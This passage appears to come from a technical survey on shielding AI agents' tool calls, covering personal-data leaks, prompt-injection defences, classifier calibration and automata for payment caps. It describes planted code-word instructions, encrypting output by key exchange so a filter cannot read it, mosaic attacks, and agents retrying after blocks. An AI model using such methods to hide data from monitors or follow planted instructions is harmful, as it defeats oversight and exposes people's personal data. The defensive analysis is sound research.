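Let a context k consist of the reader and what the reader knows, the personal data the company holds, and the messages sent so far. Write V(k, x) for the correct verdict on the text x in context k. Two texts u and v are equivalent if exchanging them never changes a verdict:

u ≈ v if and only if V(k, u) = V(k, v) for every context k.

Any part of the context can affect whether a text discloses personal data. "Our colleague in Oslo is on sick leave" identifies nobody to a stranger, but a supplier who knows that only Berit works in Oslo learns something about her health. "Jane Doe, 12 Mill Lane" is a harmless example on a form unless the company has a customer with that name and address. "Yes" discloses health data in reply to "Is Anna on sick leave?" but not in reply to "Are you open on Monday?"

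This relation has infinitely many classes because no two texts that are harmless on their own are equivalent. For example, an outsider could plant an instruction in a file telling the assistant to write "See you on Thursday" if Anna is on sick leave. If she is, "See you on Thursday" breaks R4, but "See you on Friday" does not. The same method separates any other pair of harmless texts. An abstraction map that depends only on an email's text therefore cannot be exact with finitely many letters.

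α may also use the history, so two letters could still be enough. But the history would have to contain everything that matters, and the shield has no record of what the reader already knows.

### Text that is a program

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examine what filters on language models' inputs and outputs can achieve. They distinguish semantic filters, which judge what a text means, from syntactic filters, which check the string itself. R4 requires a semantic filter.

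They argue that the limit on checking code arguments also applies to texts that are programs. Rice's theorem extends that limit to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no filter can determine for every emailed script whether it prints personal data. The same problem arises if the reader is another language agent that runs whatever program the email describes.

This argument is narrow because most emails are not programs. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that real texts and computer memories are finite, so the theorem does not strictly apply, although malware detection shows how hard the finite problem is. The theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter that blocks every email containing code is sound but imprecise, like the catch-all letter for code arguments. Ray proves that it is also undecidable whether a rule in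 a sufficiently powerful language can ever block anything, but describes this as separate from the meaning of texts.

### Text that the reader can decode

Another result in *LLM Censorship* holds even for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply a reversible transformation g to its output when instructed, such as an encryption. It also assumes that if a text x is forbidden, so is g(x), provided the reader can reverse g. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts of at most n tokens (the words or parts of words that a model produces), and let P be the set of permitted texts. The theorem states that

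P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

In other words, a filter that sees only the output must block everything or nothing.

In its simplest form, the proof takes a text a that the filter permits and a text b that it forbids. Let g swap a and b and leave all other texts unchanged. If the model applies g to b, it outputs a. The reader may know g and so recover b from a. The filter would therefore have to forbid a, which contradicts the assumption that it permits a. With a = "See you on Thursday" and b = "Anna is on sick leave", this is the planted code from the earlier example.

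A filter that also reads the model's input might detect the instruction to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues describe a way around this. The user and the model openly exchange two numbers, from which both can compute the same secret key using a standard method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The model then encrypts its output with this key, which a filter that sees only the exchanged messages cannot feasibly compute. Language models make arithmetic mistakes, but a model with a code interpreter could do the calculation reliably.

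The theorem is a worst-case result, in which a text counts as forbidden if the reader might know a code for it, however unlikely that is. Glukhov and colleagues say the theorem does not apply to filters that consider inputs and outputs together, and they did not study filters that examine a model's internal state.

The theorem does not cover rules based on which data the assistant has read, which is its most important gap for a shield. If Anna's records never reach the model, it cannot put them into an email, even in encoded form, although it might still guess a fact or remember one from its training.

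### Meaning spread over several messages

A text can also be harmful only when combined with others. Glukhov and colleagues call attacks that exploit this "mosaic prompts". In their example, a user asks a model in separate conversations for an email asking the recipient to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file to a remote server. Each request looks ordinary, but together the answers make a program that steals passwords.

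The office assistant could do the same by accident. One email to a supplier contains a seating plan that puts Anna at desk 14, and another mentions that the person at desk 14 is on sick leave. Whichever email goes out second lets the supplier infer that Anna is on sick leave.

Glukhov and colleagues assume that the filter checks each message separately. A shield can do better because it keeps a summary of the history, but an exact summary would have to include everything each outsider has learned. The amount an outsider can learn has no upper limit, and outsiders can also share what they know. However, the attack works only if the attacker knows how to put the pieces together.

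### Exact strings, formats and lengths

A program can easily check many properties of text, such as whether an email contains "Anna Berg", contains sixteen digits in the format of a card number, or is longer than 200 characters. One could therefore argue that R4 is no harder to enforce than the rule about /prod.

But these checks enforce a different rule, such as "no email contains any of these strings". An email with "A. Berg" or a misspelled name passes. A match is a good reason to block an email, but an email without one may still be harmful. Anand and colleagues' shield checks arguments with a solver, but it uses a language model to label natural-language text at runtime because deterministic checks cannot interpret it. The shield's verdict is therefore only as reliable as those labels.

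Length is more useful, because it limits how much a message can disclose under any code. A message of n tokens from a vocabulary of N can carry at most n · log₂ N bits. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 100 × 15.6, or about 1,560 bits. Other kinds of message carry far less:

| What the outsider receives | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight fixed messages | 8 | 3 |
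| A one-hour slot in a week with 63 slots | 63 | 6 |
| A whole number from 0 to 99,999 | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| 100 tokens of free text | 50,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,560 |

These limits apply to each message. An attacker who can choose among eight fixed messages needs 520 of them to transmit as much information as 100 tokens can, but only six to transmit a salary below 100,000. The shield must therefore also limit the number of messages. A fixed limit adds only a small counter to the abstract state.

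### Ignoring the text and tracking the data

The simplest sound way to handle R4 is to ignore the content of emails. φ records whether any personal data has entered the model's context. Once it has, the shield blocks all email to outsiders, as R2 does after the assistant reads a confidential file. Encoding the data, encrypting it or splitting it across messages cannot bypass this rule, but the rule requires a correct label on every source of personal data, including the employee's own requests.

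The loss of precision is as great as for R2. Once the assistant has read one customer's record, it cannot send another customer the opening hours.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a less restrictive method. Their system is FIDES, the source of one of the policies that Palumbo and colleagues tested. A label in FIDES can list the people who may read a piece of data. If one document is for Anna, Ben and Clara and another is for Ben, Clara and David, a text based on both may go only to

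{Anna, Ben, Clara} ∩ {Ben, Clara, David} = {Ben, Clara}.

A fixed group of m people has 2ᵐ possible labels, which is a finite number.

FIDES also keeps restricted data out of the model's context. If a tool result has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To send the employee's manager a summary of some emails, the main model has a separate language model, which has no tools, write the summary. It then passes the result to send_message without adding the text to its own context. The summary keeps the label of the emails, and FIDES compares that label with the recipient. In the opening-hours example, the customer's record would stay in a variable, so the assistant could still answer the other customer.

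On AgentDojo, FIDES with suitable policies stopped every attack. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. Without enforcement, its added mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

Under FIDES, the agent's choice of calls can still reveal information. If the assistant writes to a supplier only when Anna is ill, the arrival of an email reveals her illness, whatever the email contains. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing this would essentially mean banning every tool that can write to a public place after any tool that may have read a secret. The simple rule above imposes this ban on email.

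### Templates for outgoing text

The company could also replace free text with a tool such as send_notice(to, template, date), which offers eight fixed wordings. Each template can have its own letter, and someone can check every wording in advance. If one template gives the opening hours, the assistant could still answer the customer after reading personal data.

Glukhov and colleagues propose templates of this kind, with placeholders for details such as a date or a sender's name. They argue that a small set of templates can be checked completely. Checking combinations takes more work, since eight templates allow 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five messages. The placeholders also need restrictions, because a "topic" field that accepts any text would bring back the original problem.

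Even a harmless template can reveal a secret if the secret determines which template the assistant sends. One bit is enough to reveal whether Anna is ill. A narrow reading of R4 permits this because the email itself contains no personal data, but a broader reading also forbids conveying personal data indirectly.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem by having a language model write a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain conditions and loops, but the model that writes it never sees the tools' results. A checker then gives every step inside a condition the labels of the data the condition uses. Suppose a plan emails an outsider template 3 if Anna is ill and template 5 otherwise. Both emails then carry the label of her health record, and the checker rejects the plan because outsiders may not receive health data.

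### Typed values for incoming text

Text from tools poses a similar problem, because the safety game needs a finite set of responses. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested agents that convert untrusted text into restricted types. A quarantined language model reads the text and may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The model that chooses the actions receives only these values, so it never reads free text that could contain a planted instruction.

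They built three agents. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. For a calendar agent, it turns emails into a list of time slots. For an agent that repairs software, it turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of the size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. The results were:

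| Agent | Tasks completed with free text | Tasks completed with typed values | Attacks that succeeded with free text | Attacks that succeeded with typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repair (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not hurt performance in the calendar task, where the agent mostly needs a time. Repairing software was much harder without the details in the bug report. The shopping result is weak evidence that reviews can be reduced to scores without loss, because GPT-4o wrote the reviews and the benchmark measures only how well the purchase matches the user's request.

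These types can still be infinite. A whole number without an upper limit can encode a text of any length, so each number needs a range, such as 0 to 10 in the shopping agent. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for a similar reason.

A value of the right type can also be false. An attacker might get the quarantined model to give a bad product a score of 10, and Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent such deception. Costa and colleagues include types in FIDES's labels, so that a policy can accept a yes-or-no value from an untrusted source because it carries only one bit. This would be a serious mistake for R1, because the confirmation is itself only one bit and a false "yes" is enough to delete the database.

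SPA makes no such exception, so a value extracted from an untrusted email remains untrusted whatever its type. With this strict label checking, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% in a version with several related requests per task. Attacks succeeded in 0% and 0.2% of cases, respectively. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss in task completion to the checks that keep untrusted data out of important actions. A shield that only had to stop personal data from leaving the company would probably reduce task completion less.

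### Asking a person

An email that fits no template can go to the employee for approval. The shield then enforces the rule "no free text to outsiders unless the employee has approved it". This rule doesn't depend on what the text means, so the shield can enforce it exactly, as long as the mail tool sends the approved text unchanged.

Whether the email also complies with R4 depends on the employee's judgement. The theorem on decodable text applies to people as well as programs, and an employee who sees only "See you on Thursday" cannot know that it is a code. Showing the employee which files the assistant had read before it wrote the email would help.

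Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them properly, and that attackers can exploit this. If templates cover the routine emails, the employee has fewer requests to read.

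## Using a learned classifier to assign the classes

Templates and human approval restrict what the assistant can write to outsiders, but a company may want it to answer customers in ordinary sentences without asking the employee each time. A classifier then has to identify the emails that contain personal data. It is usually a language model, like the one that labels text for MENTOR, and gives each call a score s that is higher for riskier calls. α assigns the letter "contains personal data" if s reaches a threshold θ, and the shield blocks that letter.

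Two error rates describe the classifier at a given threshold:

- The miss rate is β = P(s < θ | the call breaks the rule).
- The false-block rate is P(s ≥ θ | the call complies).

A lower threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless calls. Ray checks this trade-off on an artificial judge. Its scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for compliant calls and 2.5 for violating ones. The error rates of this judge are:

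| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.17 | 1% | 43% |
| −0.59 | 0.1% | 72% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, implies that no other rule based on the same scores can block fewer harmless calls at the same miss rate. Additional information, such as a list of the files the assistant has read, can help, but only if the classifier uses it well.

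### What remains of the proof

Call an error unsafe if the classifier gives a violating call a permitted letter, or if it makes φ record a less restrictive state than the true one. The soundness proof still covers every run without an unsafe error, so

P(the run breaks the rule) ≤ P(at least one unsafe error in the run).

This replaces a certainty with a probability, but only for rules that depend on the classifier, which R3 does not.

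Some uses of a classifier do not reduce safety. Suppose the shield already blocks all external email once personal data has entered the context. A classifier that blocks some of the remaining emails only makes the shield stricter. Its misses become dangerous when the company uses it to permit emails that the simple rule would block, which is the main reason to want a classifier.

### How misses add up

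If a run contains H violating calls and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

With β = 1% and H = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. Reducing it to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.1%, and at that rate the artificial judge blocks 72% of harmless calls.

Fifty violating calls are a lot for a well-behaved agent. If each call independently breaks the rule with probability q, Ray's formula becomes 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. With q = 10%, the same classifier lets at least one violation through in 4.9% of runs. An attacker who controls the agent can push q towards 1, for instance by making it retry after every block.

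The independence assumption is doubtful too. A classifier that doesn't recognise Norwegian addresses will miss every email that contains one. Without the assumption, if the miss rate is 1% and each run has fifty violating calls, the chance of at least one miss in a run can be anywhere from 1%, if all misses fall in the same runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one.

### A wrong letter that stays in the state

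If φ depends on the classifier, a single miss can affect many later calls. Suppose the assistant reads the salary table and the classifier labels it harmless. φ stays in the state "nothing confidential read", so the shield doesn't enforce R2 for the rest of the run. It permits every email to an outsider, even if it identifies each recipient correctly, so one error can cause many violations. After the first such email, the history breaks R2 while the abstract state remains safe, which violates C3.

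False alarms also persist. If the classifier wrongly labels 2% of harmless files as confidential, and its errors are independent, an assistant that reads thirty harmless files loses access to external email in 45% of runs (1 − 0.98³⁰).

One remedy is to let the shield keep several possible states. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply this to an airplane that estimates its position on a taxiway from camera images. Their classifier returns a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every position in the set:

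Permit(Z) = the intersection of Permit(z) over all z in Z.

If the classifier were unsure whether a file was confidential, the office assistant's set of possible states would be {nothing confidential read, something confidential read}, and the shield would block external email because it is forbidden in the second state. In the taxiing study, this method made unsafe states less likely than they were with a shield that assumed perfect perception.

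The method only partly applies here. An airplane gets a new image at every step, so a later classification can correct an earlier mistake, but the shield may classify a file only once. Reclassifying the whole context before each external email could correct a mistake, though the shield may well repeat it.

Scarbro and colleagues find that risk also accumulates this way under shields with perfect perception. They bound the risk over n steps by 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided that the start is safe, the agent always has a permitted action, and each permitted action has a risk of at most λ. For λ = 1% and n = 50, the bound is again 39.5%.

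### Calibrating the threshold

The company can choose the threshold from examples with a method called conformal risk control. It treats the classifier as a black box and works as follows:

1. Collect n violating calls that nobody has used to train the classifier, and have people check the labels.
2. Score the calls and sort the scores from lowest to highest: v₁, v₂, …, vₙ.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable risk for a whole run, and H, the maximum number of calls in a run. The target for each violating call is τ = δ/H.
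4. Compute k = ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋, the whole number just below or equal to (n + 1)τ.
5. Set θ = v_k. If k = 0, block every call.

The method assumes that a new violating call is exchangeable with the n collected ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 calls is equally likely. This holds, for example, if all the calls are independent draws from the same source. Leaving ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. The shield misses the call only if its score is below v_k, which places it among the k lowest of the n + 1 scores. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most τ. Ties do not raise this probability because the shield blocks scores equal to the threshold.

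For a run of at most H calls, the risks add up to at most H · δ/H = δ. This is a union bound, so the misses within a run don't need to be independent.

The threshold blocks everything unless (n + 1)τ is at least 1. With δ = 0.05 and H = 50, the target is τ = 0.001, so the company needs at least 999 labelled violations. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single mislabelled example can determine how much harmless email the shield blocks.

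Even then, the guarantee is only an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With 999 violations and continuous scores, the true miss rate exceeds 0.1% for about 37% of those sets. For more confidence in the threshold actually chosen, the company can use an exact binomial limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses this limit in a program that stops unpromising agent runs early, because conformal thresholds could miss their target with few examples. The stricter guarantee needs about three times as much data. For δ = 0.05, the minimum numbers are:

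| Calls per run | Target miss rate per call | Violations needed for the average guarantee | Violations needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 199 | 598 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Ray also describes a way to avoid dividing δ by H. The company can calibrate on whole runs and count a run as a failure if any violation in it scores below the threshold. For δ = 0.05, 19 recorded runs can then be enough. The guarantee holds only if the recorded runs are exchangeable with future ones, so it is lost if attacks become more common after calibration.

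### One threshold for each kind of argument

A single error rate for all calls can hide a dangerous class. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, divide the arguments of tool calls into roles, such as the target of an action, a credential or the content of a message. They count how often an attacker's value gets through, as a share of all values with that role. If a role makes up a fraction p of all arguments, a limit of b on the overall rate guarantees only

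rate for this role ≤ b/p.

In their data, targets made up about 12% of arguments, so an overall limit of 1% would allow attackers to set about 8% of targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, a single threshold with a 10% limit kept the overall rate at 2.9% but let through every target an attacker had changed.

The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each role, but then each role needs enough examples. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 targets per model, enough for a 1% limit. They had at most 22 credentials in any calibration set, so they had to pool credentials with targets and commands. The resulting guarantee covers only the pooled group, and the rate for credentials could still be high. An office assistant with separate thresholds for emails and file names would face the same shortage.

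In their comparison on recorded runs of six language models, separate thresholds reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.7% to zero but also flagged 30.6% of harmless arguments. Estimated task success fell from 35.1% to 25.2% when the system replaced flagged values with trusted ones, and to 9.9% when it rejected the calls. The researchers did not rerun the agents after these interventions, so an agent that can try another approach might do better.

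The limit b also depends on new data coming from the calibration distribution P. If they come from another distribution Q, the limit weakens to b + TV(P, Q), where TV is the total variation distance, so a 1% limit becomes 11% when the distance is 0.1. When Rahman and colleagues tested thresholds on a different kind of attack, a single threshold from the old data let through 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating separate thresholds on the new attacks reduced the rate to 0.04%, but with the least informative scores this required intervening on 84% of harmless arguments.

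### Twenty-three judges

Ray measured how well existing models could do this job. Twenty-three judges, including open and commercial language models and dedicated safety classifiers, scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo. The 97 user tasks counted as compliant and the 35 attacker goals as violations. The judges received only the text of each instruction, without a tool call or history.

A common measure of such a judge is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random compliant text, with ties counting half. The AUCs of the 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. But the AUC alone doesn't determine how many harmless calls a judge blocks at a given miss rate. The artificial judge with the normal distributions has an AUC of 0.96 and still blocks 43% of harmless calls at a miss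 rate of 1%.

For the calibration test, Ray split the texts in half 500 times, chose a threshold on one half and tested it on the other. At δ = 0.05, with one call per run, every judge's threshold blocked everything because there were too few violations to calibrate on, and even a much better judge would have failed in the same way. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, and (18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to k = 0. Using all 35 would have given 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, and therefore k = 1.

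At δ = 0.10, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score among the 17 or 18 violations. With this threshold, Gemma-2-9B, the judge that Ray uses as a reference, missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78.0% of compliant texts (95% interval 66% to 90%). At δ = 0.20, the judge missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit of 26.4% is above the target, so the test doesn't confirm that the judge met the target.

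A false-block rate of 78% would make an assistant almost useless, but the test may exaggerate the problem because the judges weren't told who gave each instruction, which often determines whether it is a violation. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations at δ = 0.10 and blocked only 3% of compliant calls. A judge with 0.5 billion parameters could meet the same target only by blocking everything.

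A judge's performance can also vary greatly with the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, caught 85% of the violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo. It blocked about a tenth of the compliant cases in both sets. A company therefore has to measure a judge's error rates on violations of its own rules.

### When a block changes the next call

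A test on fixed texts cannot show what an agent does after a block, so Ray also ran a small local agent on AgentDojo with a judge in front of its tools. Each condition covered 949 attacked runs, with thresholds that Ray had picked without calibration:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
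| 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all proposed calls. Gemma-2-9B, a different judge, also blocked 78%, but of compliant calls only. The larger judge blocked far less, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In the 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a judge, but the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

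Blocking also caused some attacks to succeed. In a repeat of 389 runs, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. After a block, the agent tries something else, which may also be harmful.

Ray proves that recordings of an agent without a shield are not enough to determine how well a shield will work. The proof uses two systems that behave identically until something blocks a call, so recordings without blocks cannot distinguish them. After a block, the first system stops safely but the second may propose a new violation, so preventing all violations requires more intervention in the second system. Retries can also undermine calibration, because a reworded violation may score lower than the examples used to set the threshold.

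A shield can do better if it remembers what it has blocked. In a two-step model by Ray, the first call has a high score in 40% of runs and breaks the rule in 80% of those. With a low score, it breaks the rule in 20%. If the shield blocks the first call, the agent proposes a second, which always has the same score. This call is a violation in 60% of cases after a blocked high score and in 2% after a blocked low score. With the risk limited to 5%, the best shields block the following numbers of compliant calls per run:

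| What the shield uses | Compliant calls blocked per run |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0.551 |
| Current score and step number | 0.863 |
| One fixed threshold | 1.137 |

In this model, one extra bit in φ, recording whether the blocked call had a high score, is enough to achieve the best result.

### A margin for misleading text

Text that an attacker has written to mislead the judge can lower the scores of violating calls and so raise the miss rate. Calibration on ordinary violations doesn't account for this. Ray adds a margin to the bound. Let ρ limit how much the attacker can change what the judge reads, for instance the number of inserted tokens. Let η(ρ) be the largest increase in the miss rate that such a change can cause at any threshold. The probability that a run breaks the rule is then at most

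min{1, δ + H · η(ρ)}.

With δ = 0.05 and H = 50, a margin of one percentage point raises the bound from 5% to 55%. A margin of 1.9 points raises it to 100%, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

The company can compensate by calibrating to the stricter target δ/H − η(ρ), if this is positive. In the example, the margin η(ρ) would have to be below 0.1 percentage points. A margin of 0.05 points would leave a target of 0.05% and double the required number of labelled violations to 1,999.

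It is hard to find a margin that holds for every permitted change. Testing a judge against particular texts shows only that the margin must be at least as large as the worst effect found. Ray lists a method for verifying an upper limit for rewritten text as an open problem. Until one exists, it is safer to keep the attacker's text away from the judge, for example by using typed values.

### Verdicts derived from uncertain facts

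A verdict can also depend on several uncertain labels. Suppose one message has a 45% chance of containing a business secret and another has a 25% chance. A program that treats everything below 50% as harmless will permit an email based on both, even though the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70%.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate such risks for rules in Datalog, the language that FORGE uses. In their main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file a, combines the result with file b and sends it to a supplier. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if

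(a is sensitive and the removal fails) or b is sensitive.

Two inequalities hold however the facts depend on each other:

- P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))
- P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The first limits the bracket to min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1, and the second limits the whole expression to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. A company that blocks emails at a risk of 30% or more would permit this one if it assumed independence, although the true risk could be 30%.

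Multiplying probabilities can give a much larger error. If the agent runs the same removal tool twice, assuming independence gives a failure rate of 0.1² = 1%. But the tool will probably miss the same name both times, in which case the rate stays at 10%. Similarly, if two judges each miss 10% of violations, a shield that blocks whenever either one flags an action may still miss up to 10%.

For longer derivations, the exact worst case is the solution of a linear program over all joint distributions that fit the known probabilities and the rules. With n facts, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. This gives a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. Every real joint distribution satisfies its constraints, so its maximum cannot be below the true worst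 case.

By default, the method assumes nothing about how facts depend on each other. The engineer can declare that two facts are independent, or that they tend to occur together or apart, and this can make the bound tighter. A wrong declaration can make the bound too low.

The tests used command-line and tool-calling tasks with randomly generated probabilities. An action counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a limit, so the tests measure the accuracy of the calculation, not how often data leak. On the command-line tasks, the method caught every unsafe action, as its soundness proof requires, and took 0.22 seconds on average. A simulation that assumed the files were independent missed 4% of unsafe actions at a limit of 20% and 17% at a limit of 50%. When the files were correlated, this assumption caused the simulation to block safe actions. At the 20% limit, only 61% of its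 blocks were justified, compared with 98% for the new method.

The bound depends on accurate failure probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues estimate failure rates from trials with known answers, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, and assume that attackers cannot influence the failures. This is a strong assumption for a classifier that reads email from outsiders. The worst-case risk can also approach 100% in long runs, as the agent combines more data. For twenty files with a 5% risk each, the bound is 100%, whereas the risk would be 64% if the failures were independent.

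A finite shield could use the same idea to avoid an all-or-nothing label for R2. φ would store an upper bound on the probability that the assistant has read something confidential, rounded up to a whole percentage point, so it would need 101 values. Each time the assistant read a file, the shield would add that file's risk to the bound, and it would block external email once the bound exceeded a limit. Rounding up keeps the bound valid, but with a limit of 5%, reading six files at 1% each would stop external email for the rest of the run.

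## Rules that compare data across calls

R3, which caps payments to each payee at 1,000 a day, doesn't need a classifier, but the shield has to store the day's earlier payments for any number of payees.

### Why no finite summary is exact

Suppose a filter has N memory states and enforces R3 exactly, so it permits every transfer within the cap and blocks all others. It may read each call in full, including the account number. Take N + 1 payees, and for each payee i let hᵢ be the history with a single transfer of 600 to i. There are more of these histories than memory states, so for some two payees i and j the filter is in the same state after hᵢ as after hⱼ. Now the agent proposes transfer(i, 600):

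- after hᵢ, the total for i would be 1,200, which R3 forbids;
- after hⱼ, the total for i would be 600, which R3 permits.

The filter receives the same call in the same state, so it gives the same verdict both times, and one of the verdicts is wrong. The argument works for every N, so R3 has no exact finite-state abstraction.

α may use the history, so it could add up the payments itself and give each transfer one of two letters, "within the cap" or "over the cap". But this only moves the memory from φ to α.

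A fixed list of payees makes the number of states finite but still far too large. If amounts are whole numbers, each payee's total can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000. Any two different combinations of totals need separate states, because some payment is permitted after one and forbidden after the other. Ten payees therefore require 1,001¹⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

### One cap for all payees

Capping the day's total across all payees at 1,000 is a sound finite substitute. No single payee can receive more than the overall total, so R3 holds whenever this stricter cap holds. φ then stores one number instead of one for each payee.

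Rounding every payment up to the next hundred makes the game even smaller. The total then has 11 possible values and transfers need 11 letters (ten for amounts up to 1,000 and one for anything larger), so the table has 121 entries.

As a result, the shield blocks many payments that R3 permits. For example, it blocks a payment of 600 to Ben because Anna has already received 600. If the assistant has to pay twenty suppliers 200 each, R3 permits all twenty payments, but the shield blocks every payment after the fifth. Rounding causes more of these spurious blocks, since a payment of 101 counts as 200 and five of them use up the cap with only 505 spent.

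The company can reduce these blocks by sorting payees into ten groups by the last digit of their account numbers and giving each group its own cap. This is still sound, and two payees interfere with each other only if their last digits match. Because the groups don't affect one another, the company can run ten copies of the small shield instead of building a single table for all ten groups, which would need 11¹⁰ states, about 26 billion. The company could go further and run one copy for each payee, but that would take the shield beyond finite automata.

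### Three richer machines

Symbolic automata change only the arrows of a finite automaton. Each arrow carries a predicate on the current call in place of a single letter. For example, this machine rejects any single payment above the cap:

```
ok  -- transfer(p, v), v ≤ 1000 -->  ok
ok  -- transfer(p, v), v > 1000 -->  broken
```

A symbolic automaton's predicates can describe infinitely many amounts, but they can't refer to an earlier call. Replacing the predicates with their cells turns the symbolic automaton into an ordinary finite automaton. The proof about R3 therefore applies to symbolic automata too, because it already allowed the filter to read each call in full.

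Register automata, which Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced in 1994, add a fixed number of memory cells. The machine can store a data value in a register and later test whether a new value equals it. One register, r, is enough for the stricter version of R1 in which every deletion under /prod needs its own confirmation:

```
none     -- user confirms p; r := p          -->  pending
none     -- delete p under /prod             -->  broken
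pending  -- user confirms p; r := p          -->  pending
pending  -- delete p under /prod, p = r      -->  none
pending  -- delete p under /prod, p ≠ r      -->  broken
```

All other calls leave the state unchanged. This works for infinitely many paths, but a second confirmation overwrites the first, so keeping three confirmations open would take three registers.

A machine with a fixed number of registers can't enforce a rule such as "pay no one twice on the same day". After the agent pays k + 1 different people in a day, at least one of them is missing from the machine's k registers. The machine can't tell that person from someone who has never been paid, although the rule forbids paying the former again and permits paying the latter.

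Automata on data words remove this limit. A data word is a sequence in which every position has a letter from a finite alphabet and a data value from an infinite set. For a transfer, the letter can be the amount and the value can be the payee. One kind, the class-memory automaton, stores for each data value the state it entered when it last read that value. R3 then takes a few lines:

```
on transfer(p, v):
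    t = stored state for p, or 0 if p is new
    if t + v ≤ 1000: store t + v for p
    otherwise:       broken
```

If amounts are whole numbers and all amounts over 1,000 share a letter, this machine has 1,002 states and expresses one day of R3 exactly. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the machine's memory grows by one entry with each new payee.

More expressive machines are harder to analyse. Checking emptiness means deciding whether a machine accepts any sequence, which an engineer can use to find out whether a rule can ever be broken. Checking inclusion means deciding whether every run that obeys one rule also obeys another. Synthesis means finding a winning strategy in the game the rule defines, or showing that none exists.

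| Machine | What it can compare | Emptiness | Inclusion | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic automaton | a call with constants | decidable if the predicates are | decidable if the predicates are | decidable if the predicates are |
| Register automaton with equality tests | a call with a fixed number of stored values | decidable | undecidable in general, decidable for deterministic automata | undecidable in general, decidable for deterministic automata |
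| Class-memory automaton | a call with a finite record for each data value | decidable, but with enormous worst-case running time | undecidable in general | undecidable in general |

Emptiness is decidable for register automata because only the pattern of equal and unequal values matters. Three registers have five such patterns: all equal, all different, and three in which exactly two are equal. An algorithm can search these patterns instead of the infinitely many values, and Ray notes that polynomial space is enough for the search.

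Synthesis is at least as hard as checking whether an automaton accepts every sequence, which is a special case of inclusion. If the environment makes all the choices, the system can win only if the automaton accepts every sequence the environment might produce.

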